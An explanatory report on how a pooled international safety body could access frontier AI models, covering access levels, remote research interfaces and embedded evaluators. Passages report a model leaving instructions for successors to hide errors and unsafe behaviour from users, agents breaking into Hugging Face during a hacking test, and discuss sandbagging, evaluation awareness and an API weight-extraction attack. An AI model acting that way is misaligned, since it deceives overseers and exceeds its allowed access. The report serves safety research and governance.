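# How an international research body could get access to frontier AI models

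## Why a pooled safety research body would have to borrow its models

Several proposals for international AI governance include a shared research centre. Many countries would pool money, computing power and scientists there to study AI safety: how AI systems fail, how people misuse them, and how to prevent both. The scientists would study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, but would not build them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train and hold these models, so the centre would depend on the access those companies gave it.

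### What the research body would be

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four institutions that states might want. One would build expert consensus, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a third would spread access to advanced AI. The fourth, the AI Safety Project, would do technical research. It is modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion experiment in southern France. The Project would recruit leading experts and give them engineers, large computing resources and access to models, "obtained via agreements with leading AI developers".

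Ho and colleagues list model access as one of the Project's two key challenges (the other is that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that make the models). A scientist with access might copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and so obtain the model itself. Without copying the weights, she might still train an imitation on the model's outputs, or learn enough about its architecture and training to help a rival rebuild it. To reduce these risks, Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up information, controlling how researchers reach the model, and reviewing work internally. Restricting membership is in tension with their long-term aim of broad membership, which is meant to let the Project's findings inform AI development around the world.

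Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, raised the same problem in an essay on a "CERN for AI" after the 2024 Seoul AI summit. It said that a CERN-like body studying frontier models would need "privileged, structured access" to them, along with training data and other material on their design and operation. Structured access means that outsiders use a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights. The comparison with CERN is weakest on this point, because CERN's member states pooled their funds to build the accelerators that its physicists use, whereas an AI body could pool funds for data centres and still not have the models it wanted to study.

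The Chatham House essay argues that an intergovernmental body would still be worth having because it might broker access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single lab could do alone. A developer can examine its own models as deeply as it likes, but not a competitor's.

### Whether any states have founded one

By early December 2026, no group of states appears to have founded such a body, though governments had created or called for loosely similar initiatives. In February, the United Nations appointed a 40-member scientific panel that will publish annual reports, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The panel is close to Ho and colleagues' consensus commission. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. China describes its purpose as cooperation and global governance, according to Reuters'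 *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026).

The autumn's proposals mostly concern rules. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 political leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification. The call does not establish an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Around 400 scientists then asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety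 and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a role for the existing network of national testing institutes, but not to a laboratory. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General was still urging states to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, suggests Britain might still secure global guardrails through its G20 presidency if the United States and China join in.

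Two new laboratories are closer precedents. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced one of them, a British centre that will use AI to strengthen defences against biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' share will come as credits and model access rather than cash. So developers will sometimes contribute access instead of money, though in this case they did so for one government and one field.

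The closest thing to a pooled body is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, it will be a non-profit laboratory that hires its own researchers and chooses its own projects. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help, and the seven states are considering adding 100 million GPU hours a year. EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. It has the pooled resources that Ho and colleagues describe but not the safety agenda, and the launch announcement includes no arrangement to study other companies' frontier models.

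### Why ordinary customer access would not do

Developers already sell access to their models, and a research body could open an account like any other customer. But it would get the finished product, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The developer may also use separate programs, called classifiers, to screen what goes in and comes out, and it limits how many questions a customer can ask in a given time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such guardrails can hide what a model is capable of, and that the limits on use can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result.

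If a commercial model refuses to tell a researcher how to make a pathogen more transmissible, it may lack the information, it may have been trained to withhold it, or a classifier may have blocked its answer. Each would be a different finding about safety, but a researcher with only a customer's access can't tell which applies. Finding out requires a version without the refusal training, a way to turn off the classifiers, or access to the model's reasoning before it answered.

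Customers cannot answer some other questions at all. Finding out when an unwanted behavior appeared in training requires checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at successive points in time. Finding out why it appeared probably also requires the training data and a conversation with the engineers who chose it. Replication is difficult too, because Charnock and colleagues stress that independent researchers must be able to return to the same model after newer versions have replaced it, and a developer has no duty to keep selling them the old one. A model can also pose risks before it goes on sale. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration promised mechanisms for shutting a model down "during training and internal use", when it has no customers.

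### Kinds and levels of access

Researchers classify access by how much of the model it exposes. With black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its outputs, for example to grade its answers to a thousand chemistry questions. Grey-box access also exposes some internal values, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Researchers can use these to see when a model that gave a harmless answer was close to giving a dangerous one.

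White-box access gives researchers full access to a model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and its gradients (which show how a small change to each number would alter the result). A researcher might look in the activations for a pattern that accompanies lying, then suppress it and see whether the lying stops. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers can do such work without receiving a copy of the model, either through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers or at the developer's site.

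There is also outside-the-box access, which means access to what surrounds a model: training data, source code, internal test results, documents and staff. An example would be reading the developer's full report on its own tests, including the runs that went badly. Charnock and colleagues discuss much of this as "model information".

They treat model access and model information as separate dimensions and add a third, the time the outsider gets. They use the three to define access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

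| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: questions to the model, to checkpoints and to versions without harmlessness training; its raw reasoning; classifiers on or off | Grey-box: further training on the outsider's own data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, classifier responses | White-box: full activations and gradients, further training towards a goal the outsider defines, direct testing of classifiers |
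| Information | Topics in and out of the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, safeguards and how well they perform, assertions about internal tests | Settings and tools used in deployment, detailed description of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, classifier thresholds, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
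| Might suit | Minor updates, or new models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1, which is labelled "black-box", goes well beyond what a customer can buy, since it includes checkpoints and models without their usual restraints. AL2 adds less than its name suggests. Charnock and colleagues describe it as "substantial information", but it includes no more about training data than AL1 because they found no developer that had disclosed more. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach today. AL3 is more speculative. In January 2026 they wrote that white-box methods had proved useful on openly available models but that no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed one.

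The levels are meant to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the word vague. Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents and concede that actual practice may differ from them. The time evaluators get seems to fall short even of AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two 2025 Anthropic models.

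More of one kind of access does not reliably make up for less of another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, remains very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has read the whole training set. Deeper access also takes longer to use.

The levels don't specify who receives access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into the part of the model that a developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and the group the recipient belongs to. Their examples of groups include governments and their safety institutes, trusted auditors, and research communities. A pooled research body would belong to governments and employ scientists from many places, so a developer with terms for each of these groups would still have none ready for the pooled body.

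### Research, evaluation and inspection

Much of the confusion about what such a body needs comes from conflating research, evaluation and inspection. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills, shows how they differ. A research team wants to understand what happens inside a model when it sandbags, and whether some method could detect sandbagging in any model. An evaluation team must judge whether a particular model is sandbagging, often shortly before its release. An inspector checks whether the developer ran the tests required by law or by its own promises.

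Ho and colleagues separate research from inspection in their list of functions, placing safety research under science and compliance monitoring under rulemaking. But they include the evaluation of dangerous characteristics in research, and list audits and evaluations as ways to monitor compliance. The two functions overlap because an evaluator uses methods that researchers invented, and an inspector may rely on the evaluator's result.

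Evaluators and safety researchers need different kinds of access. Evaluators of a forthcoming model need that model itself, while researchers can often work with an older one. Ho and colleagues point out that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internals how it computes its answers, requires weights and architecture but may not need the latest and most sensitive models. Researchers do need more time, since twenty business days of access makes sense before a product launch but is too short for a scientific programme. They also have to publish if others are to build on their work, whereas evaluators can report privately to the developer or a government.

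Charnock and colleagues wrote their access levels for evaluation, and most existing arrangements between developers and outsiders also serve evaluation, so these arrangements are only partial evidence of what developers would allow for research. If a developer has let an evaluator fine-tune its model for a month, the technical means exist and the developer has found the security risk tolerable at least once. But it might not let forty scientists do the same for three years on questions they choose themselves. An evaluation gives the developer something to show customers and regulators when it releases a model, while the benefits of open-ended research come later and are less certain.

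### Where the researchers work, and by what right

Anyone setting up the body still has two choices to make. One is where its researchers work. They could stay at their own desks and use the model through a research API, a remote programming interface that offers more than customers get. They could move into the developer's offices for a time. Or they could use the model in a secure enclave, a guarded room or building that nothing leaves unchecked.

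The other choice is the legal basis for access. The body could negotiate an agreement with each developer, or it could rely on a mandate, a legal duty to give access that a government or the EU enforces. Either can apply to any of the three places. For example, a law could require a developer to open an interface, and a contract can let a visiting scientist work in the developer's offices.

The two founding texts differ on what would entitle the body to use developers' models. Ho and colleagues assume agreements with developers, but admit that adequate ones may be hard to negotiate. Chatham House doubts that developers' voluntary commitments to admit selected researchers will mean much without "hard regulatory requirements" beneath them, and points to aerospace, where companies must share information to meet safety rules. Ho and colleagues also see conflicting considerations about where the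 research should happen. The risk of theft is a reason to confine researchers to a narrow interface or a guarded room. But they suspect that safety research goes best close to where developers build the models, so they propose dual appointments for the developers' own safety staff.

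## The case for remote access through a research interface

Letting the body's researchers work from their own desks is the easiest of the three options to arrange. The weights stay on the developer's servers, nobody has to move or get a building pass, and one interface can serve scientists in many countries. Ho and colleagues treat a narrow interface mainly as a protection against theft. Others go further and argue that a good interface would let outsiders run most of the experiments they could run if they had the model itself.

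### Structured access

The idea of structured access came out of a debate among AI researchers over which models and code to release and which to withhold. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that people can use without having the file.

A developer who can control only what information to release has no good option between giving users full use of a model and giving them none. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried that it would produce offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could use the model fully, while the rest could not use it at all. Microsoft also could not have taken back the released file if the chatbot had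 turned out worse than expected.

An interface gives the developer two further kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what, and how often. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the model's safeguards through training or building a copy of it. The developer can tighten either kind at any time and cut off users who break the rules.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggests two arrangements for safety research. A researcher could upload a program that analyzes the model's internals, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Shevlane compares this to privacy-preserving work on health data, where scientists submit their code and get back only the results. Alternatively, the developer could open the internals to approved researchers who promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. The paper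 also proposes special logins for researchers and access to checkpoints.

Shevlane accepts that a research interface, by default, leaves the developer in charge of who may study its product, but argues that the technical arrangement doesn't determine who makes the decisions. A neutral third party could decide who gets access, or a central repository could host many developers' models under common rules.

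### What researchers need from an interface

Shevlane left open how much an interface would have to offer. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated this by looking at what safety researchers do with models. They collected the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, added papers that cited them, and filtered both groups for relevance. For each of the 66 remaining papers, they recorded which model the researchers studied, how they accessed it, and what they did with it. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

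They sort access into five kinds, and recommend that developers build research APIs offering some of them.

| Kind of access | What a researcher can do with it | Place in the recommended research API |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically, see how likely the model was to choose each word, change how it chooses | Included |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples, towards a custom goal, or with rewards | Training on examples for all; the rest for trusted researchers who need it |
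| Inspecting internals | Read weights, activations and gradients | Left out |
| Modifying internals | Change weights or activations and watch the effect | Left out |
| Supporting material | Study training data, checkpoints, families of related models, and facts about design and training | Model families and information about the model, with the sensitive parts for the most trusted |

A model family is a set of models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning, so that a researcher can tell what effect that difference has. Bucknall and Trager also ask developers to keep old versions available after newer ones come out.

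In 32 of the 66 papers, the researchers or their employer had built the model they studied. Another 22 papers used open models, six used only an API, and six used a mixture. Only one of the 18 academic papers used a developer's internal access. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) or interpretability relied on an API alone. Five of the six API papers were evaluations, which mostly require just a model's answers.

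Counting what researchers did is an imperfect guide to what they need, because people choose projects to suit the access they have. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. Bucknall and Trager describe a case in which an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings, then learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

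The recommended API leaves out the model's internals, which interpretability research needs most. Bucknall and Trager exclude them because they are sensitive and because the methods that use them were still immature. One interviewee said that interpretability researchers would need "everything", and that an API might one day provide this but couldn't yet. Interviewees disagreed about whether someone could experiment on internals without learning secrets. One thought it possible to map where a model stores a fact without seeing the numbers. Another replied that any such tool would reveal the model's architecture.

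### One experiment, step by step

A year later, a team at Northeastern University showed that researchers could run experiments on a model's internals through an interface, at least for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a programming library for writing these experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service that runs them.

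One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. A researcher suspects that three neurons, out of the thousands in one middle layer, can reverse the meaning of what the model writes. To test this, she wants to give the model the words "The truth is the", set those three neurons to a high value, and see which word comes next.

She starts on her own computer, with an outline of the model that has its structure but not its weights. Her instructions take about three lines of code. NNsight converts them into what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, a precise list of the calculations she wants and the points where they attach to the model. Each attachment either reads a value out of the model or writes a new one in. The software can check for many errors before anything runs.

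Her computer then sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF passes it to the machines that already have the model loaded. A very large model is split across many processors, each of which receives the whole graph but holds only part of the weights. The machines run her prompt through the model, pause at the chosen layer to overwrite the values of the three neurons, then finish the run. With those values raised, the model produces "lie", for instance, instead of "truth".

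The server returns only the values that she marked for saving. In this experiment she saved the model's output, so the remaining activations stay on the server. She could have asked for even less by having the server compute a single number, such as the change in the model's preference between two words. Her change to the model is temporary, so the next researcher finds it unaltered.

If the model were closed, the developer would also have to check, before returning results, whether the researcher may see that kind of value and how much data she has already taken. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes capping the amount of data that leaves the service. Bau, who directs NDIF, argues that researchers could do their full range of work with very small downloads because the server does the heavy calculation. Stealing the weights would then take the combined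 download allowance of all users for months or years, and a watchful host would notice.

Rough arithmetic shows why this is plausible. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. If an average experiment returned ten megabytes, it would take 200,000 experiments to send out that much data. NDIF has tested the mechanics of remote research, but it can't show that such a cap would stop a determined thief, because anyone can already download the models it serves.

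Developers' own staff have worked in a similar way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that let researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Because Garçon ran whatever code its users wrote, they could not safely share a running model, and each needed a separate copy. Intervention graphs remove the need for separate copies, and a developer could also examine a graph before running it, which is harder with arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer closed models this way, and urge them to do so.

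### NDIF's present scale

NDIF began with a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the University of Illinois supercomputing centre, supplies the computing power. As of April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claimed more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations. NDIF is free to use, and its largest models include Llama 3.1 405B and, according to NDIF's *Get Started*, versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

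These figures show that one modest public grant can give many research groups access to the internals of large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that sharing saves time, because NDIF's users don't have to wait for a model to load. With models of at least three billion weights, the experiments themselves also ran faster on NDIF than on a machine reserved for one researcher. But even the largest hosted models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the frontier. NDIF also isn't an international service. Anyone may install the software on their own machines, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits use of the publicly funded computers to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

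### What developers offer over the network

No developer is known to offer outsiders anything like NDIF for a closed frontier model. Developers offer three other kinds of access: cheaper use of the ordinary product, early or unrestricted versions for a few evaluators, and lighter safeguards for vetted users in particular fields.

When Bucknall and Trager wrote in 2023, OpenAI was already subsidising researchers' use of its models. But one doctoral student told them that experiments large enough for statistical significance were still expensive without free credits. Such subsidies lower the price but don't give researchers deeper access to the model.

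A discussion beneath *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post on a forum for AI safety researchers, describes some of the 2026 access terms, though much of it is second-hand. According to one commenter, METR, a non-profit evaluator, has publicly said that for pre-release testing OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no comparable access to Anthropic's Fable model, which came with strict filters on questions about AI research. Outside organisations could apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security work, but the same commenter knew of no equivalent for people who study AI development.

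The gap matters for a safety research body because it would want to ask, among other things, how AI systems might speed up or subvert AI research. One commenter said that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy models. Another, who did only strategic and conceptual work, said Fable refused requests fairly often. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that safeguards meant for criminals also block safety researchers.

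Other commenters recalled that in 2023 OpenAI had been generous with access to the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to be helpful or safe. Few outsiders wanted it, because it was much less useful than the finished product. The commenters said that developers were far more reluctant to share models that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and that access to any unreleased model might now require government approval.

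### Model access parity

Safety researchers study models through interpretability and evaluation, and they now also use models to write code, run experiments and read papers. Because of this second use, *Model access for third-parties* calls for "model access parity", meaning that safety researchers outside the developers should be able to use the same models as the developers' employees.

The post argues that as AI takes over more research, a team's output will depend less on its headcount and more on which model it can use. It expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. If progress is steady, that delay matters little, but if progress accelerates, the same delay puts outsiders further behind each year. The post illustrates this with projections from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI development. In June 2028, the best internal model is projected to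 make software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older about twice as fast. For February 2029, the two figures are 84 and 9, so outsiders would work at roughly a ninth of the insiders' speed.

Those numbers are projections, too uncertain to rely on. According to the post, they probably overstate the gap, since many outsiders do work in which AI helps less than it does in software. If progress doesn't accelerate, the disadvantage is only a wait of a few months. The argument still raises a problem that the earlier literature missed. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager could assume that a researcher needed access only to the model under study. A body founded now could have excellent access to study a frontier model and still fall behind the developer's own safety team, because that team uses a better model to do its work.

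The post ranks five causes of the gap. Models that are never released come first, followed by delays before release. Safeguards, price and a lack of fine-tuning rank lower. According to the post, the strongest internal models weren't for sale in late June 2026. A remote interface can address all five causes if the developer is willing, since the developer's own employees mostly use the models over a network too.

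One commenter argues that developers might become willing to give outsiders access as models become more dangerous. Companies will then want to rely less on trusting their own staff, so they will have to build interfaces that stay safe even if an insider turns hostile, and those interfaces will make it easier to let outsiders in. If outsiders with access were, say, a fifth as numerous as employees, the commenter argues, the added risk could be small. The same commenter warns that people who study models need more than the ability to use them as employees do. They also need fine-tuning, access to internals, and the ability to write the start of a model's answer and let it continue.

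### What the developer learns about the researchers

Structured access depends on monitoring, because a developer can't enforce rules on use that it doesn't see. But monitoring a research body also shows the developer that body's ideas. An intervention graph is especially revealing, since it sets out exactly which part of the model a scientist suspects and what she expects to happen when she changes it. A developer who reads one could learn of a suspected flaw months before publication. It might fix the flaw, which would be welcome, or it might train the model to pass that particular test without fixing the underlying problem. The published result would then look out of date when it appeared, even though the problem remained.

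Shevlane lists user privacy as an unsolved problem. Bau sees a related problem for companies that build products on other firms' models and don't want to show their fine-tuning data to a possible competitor. He proposes a neutral host that would run the interface and keep each side's secrets from the other. The host would have to hold the weights, so the developer would lose the main attraction of remote access.

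Bucknall and Trager mention a less drastic method, from the privacy research group OpenMined. Outsiders write and test their code on a mock version of the model, then have it run remotely on the real one. The developer would see the finished test but not the failed attempts that led to it, so the method protects a researcher's early ideas better than her final ones. It works only if the mock version is similar enough to the real model for the code to run on both.

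### Models that change or disappear

Structured access appeals to developers partly because they can withdraw it, but this also makes replication difficult. Even if access continues, the developer may update the model. A scientist who repeats last year's experiment and gets a different result then can't tell whether the first finding was wrong or the model has changed.

Bucknall and Trager make stable model versions one of their core recommendations for remote access, while Bau counts it as a strength of a shared service that a host could update models automatically when someone discovers a new risk. A service could do both by keeping a frozen copy for researchers while updating the version that everyone else uses. This takes NDIF little extra work, because anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on an open-weight model can keep the file. For a closed model, the developer would have to store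 each version and keep processors available to run it, long after the model had stopped earning money.

Besides freezing the weights, the service would need to record with each result its filters, its standing instructions and the settings that control how the model picks words, because these all affect what a researcher sees. Some of the academics whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed had been unsure which model was answering them. OpenAI had recently published a list matching the model names in its papers to those in its API, which one interviewee called "hugely helpful".

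### Copying a model through its interface

Keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers doesn't fully protect them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by querying the public API. They also worked out the exact internal width of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

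One layer is a small part of a model, and the result doesn't show that anyone could recover the rest this way. But the attackers had only the access any customer could buy, and a research API is meant to return far more. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct the weights. They also note that a model's ordinary text output is enough to train an imitation of it.

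Bau's cap on downloads guards against theft of the weights, but does much less against imitation, because the text needed to imitate a model takes up so little space. The usual defence against imitation is a quota on questions, which Shevlane recommends. But evaluators complain that limits on use already leave them with too few answers for sound statistics. Bucknall and Trager would ease this conflict by giving the most sensitive access only to people the developer has reason to trust, under confidentiality agreements, with an independent board deciding case by case. That arrangement suits a pooled research body better than the general public, because the body's scientists would be few and known by name. A developer could therefore allow each of them many more questions than it allows an anonymous customer, and could trace a leak.

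## The case for placing researchers inside the developer

Researchers who work through a remote interface can only ask about what they already suspect. They won't learn that an engineer dropped a test because its results looked odd, or that a model behaves differently when the developer's own staff use it. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who misjudged how a model had been trained. The author could have avoided the mistake by talking to someone who had trained it.

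People who favour placement want outside researchers to work in the developer's offices and on its systems, where they could have such conversations. In 2026, the outsiders developers admitted were mostly embedded evaluators, assessors who work on a developer's premises and systems for a set period. They didn't come to do open-ended research, but the terms they worked under show what conditions a developer sets for outsiders working on site.

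### Why testing from outside may not be enough

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Its argument for embedding starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model with this ability might behave more safely when it recognised a test. If the model could also deceive, outsiders might not notice a problem until people were using it. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model might recognise those too.

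Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. A service like NDIF can give researchers remote access to a model's internals, but some of the evidence lies outside the model, which is the reason to work on site.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces its placement at OpenAI and sets out four questions that call for evidence from inside the company. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Apollo wants to know whether training gives models an incentive for subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

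An outsider with a good interface could begin to answer the second question, and also the fourth if the interface showed the model's raw reasoning. The first requires records of what the training rewarded, and the third requires records of how the model behaved while OpenAI's staff were using it. OpenAI has already found one such behaviour. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might never have discovered this.

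Apollo Research makes two further arguments. The first is that a developer may want the public to believe a claim about its training without publishing the evidence, and an independent party can inspect the evidence and report only the conclusion. The second is that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but detecting scheming takes additional skills that don't help a company sell its product. An outside group could gather those skills and apply them at several developers. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become normal practice, and not a favour from one cooperative company. The second argument also supports a pooled research body, which would use scarce skills at many developers.

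### What METR asked for

METR wants outsiders to be able to run experiments as well as read records. In October it proposed a way to assess the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said independent experimenters should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

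The training code matters because records show what happened but often not why. Suppose a model starts to cheat on programming tasks halfway through training. An evaluator with the records can find when the cheating began and guess that a badly designed reward caused it. To check the guess, she has to repeat that part of the training with a different reward and see whether the cheating still appears, which requires the developer's code and a large amount of its computing power.

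On 14 October, METR also asked developers to let it interview employees privately, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Its approach to incidents combines such interviews with reading the transcripts and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

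### The pledges of September 2026

Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had by then promised something close to this. Their promises came after an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

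Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained what the company meant by access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and find what it had overlooked.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't turn them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators to invite.

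That choice worried people who otherwise liked the idea. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They asked, among other things, that no frontier developer own or govern an evaluator, or do other significant business with one.

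On the day of the letter, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture would have trouble meeting the last condition because, as Tom's Guide points out, the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

### The placements so far

The first documented placement began before the pledges. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August, according to CNA. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including its monitoring of agents, and OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

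Anthropic followed in the autumn with Faculty (Accenture's specialist AI business) and then with a team from METR. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Placement | People | Time | What they may see | Devices | Whom they may talk to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
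| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One from each | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documentation | OpenAI's, which never left the premises | Some technical staff |
| Faculty at Anthropic, announced 18 September | — | — | Less than METR's team for now | — | — |
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six | — | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic's | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to treat them as colleagues |
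| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Code, datasets, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | Secure on-site environment | Employees whom OpenAI selects |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI's, on site | — |
| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Secure on-site environment | — |
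| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Model internals, including during training | Secure on-site environment | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its work |

Faculty's row is nearly empty because Anthropic said many details were still open when it announced the partnership. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but by mid-October the work was at an early stage and Faculty had more limited access than METR. The embedded evaluation described in September was therefore a plan, and METR's team was the first to get anything like it at Anthropic.

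Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third get employee-like access. The tiers also differ in rights to publish. METR's embedded team is in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first, where it reviews one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider moving SecureBio to a higher tier afterwards. A new research body would probably have to start in a low tier too, since METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its team was embedded there.

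Of these placements, Goodfire's is the closest to research. Its interpretability scientists will analyse models' internals to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. But they will do this mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR has more freedom in one respect, because it will choose its own priorities and next experiments within the single training run it may examine. A pooled body would want that freedom for years and across many models, but the longest confirmed stay in the table is four months.

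### Escorts, devices and separate teams

The first concern behind the working conditions is theft. In the July pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany both researchers on site, and they used only devices that stayed in the building. Transluce will also work on equipment that OpenAI provides. A theft that METR reported in August helps explain why a developer might insist on this. Earlier in the year, attackers had stolen one of METR's keys to public models. They would have gained far more from a METR laptop that held notes on an unreleased model.

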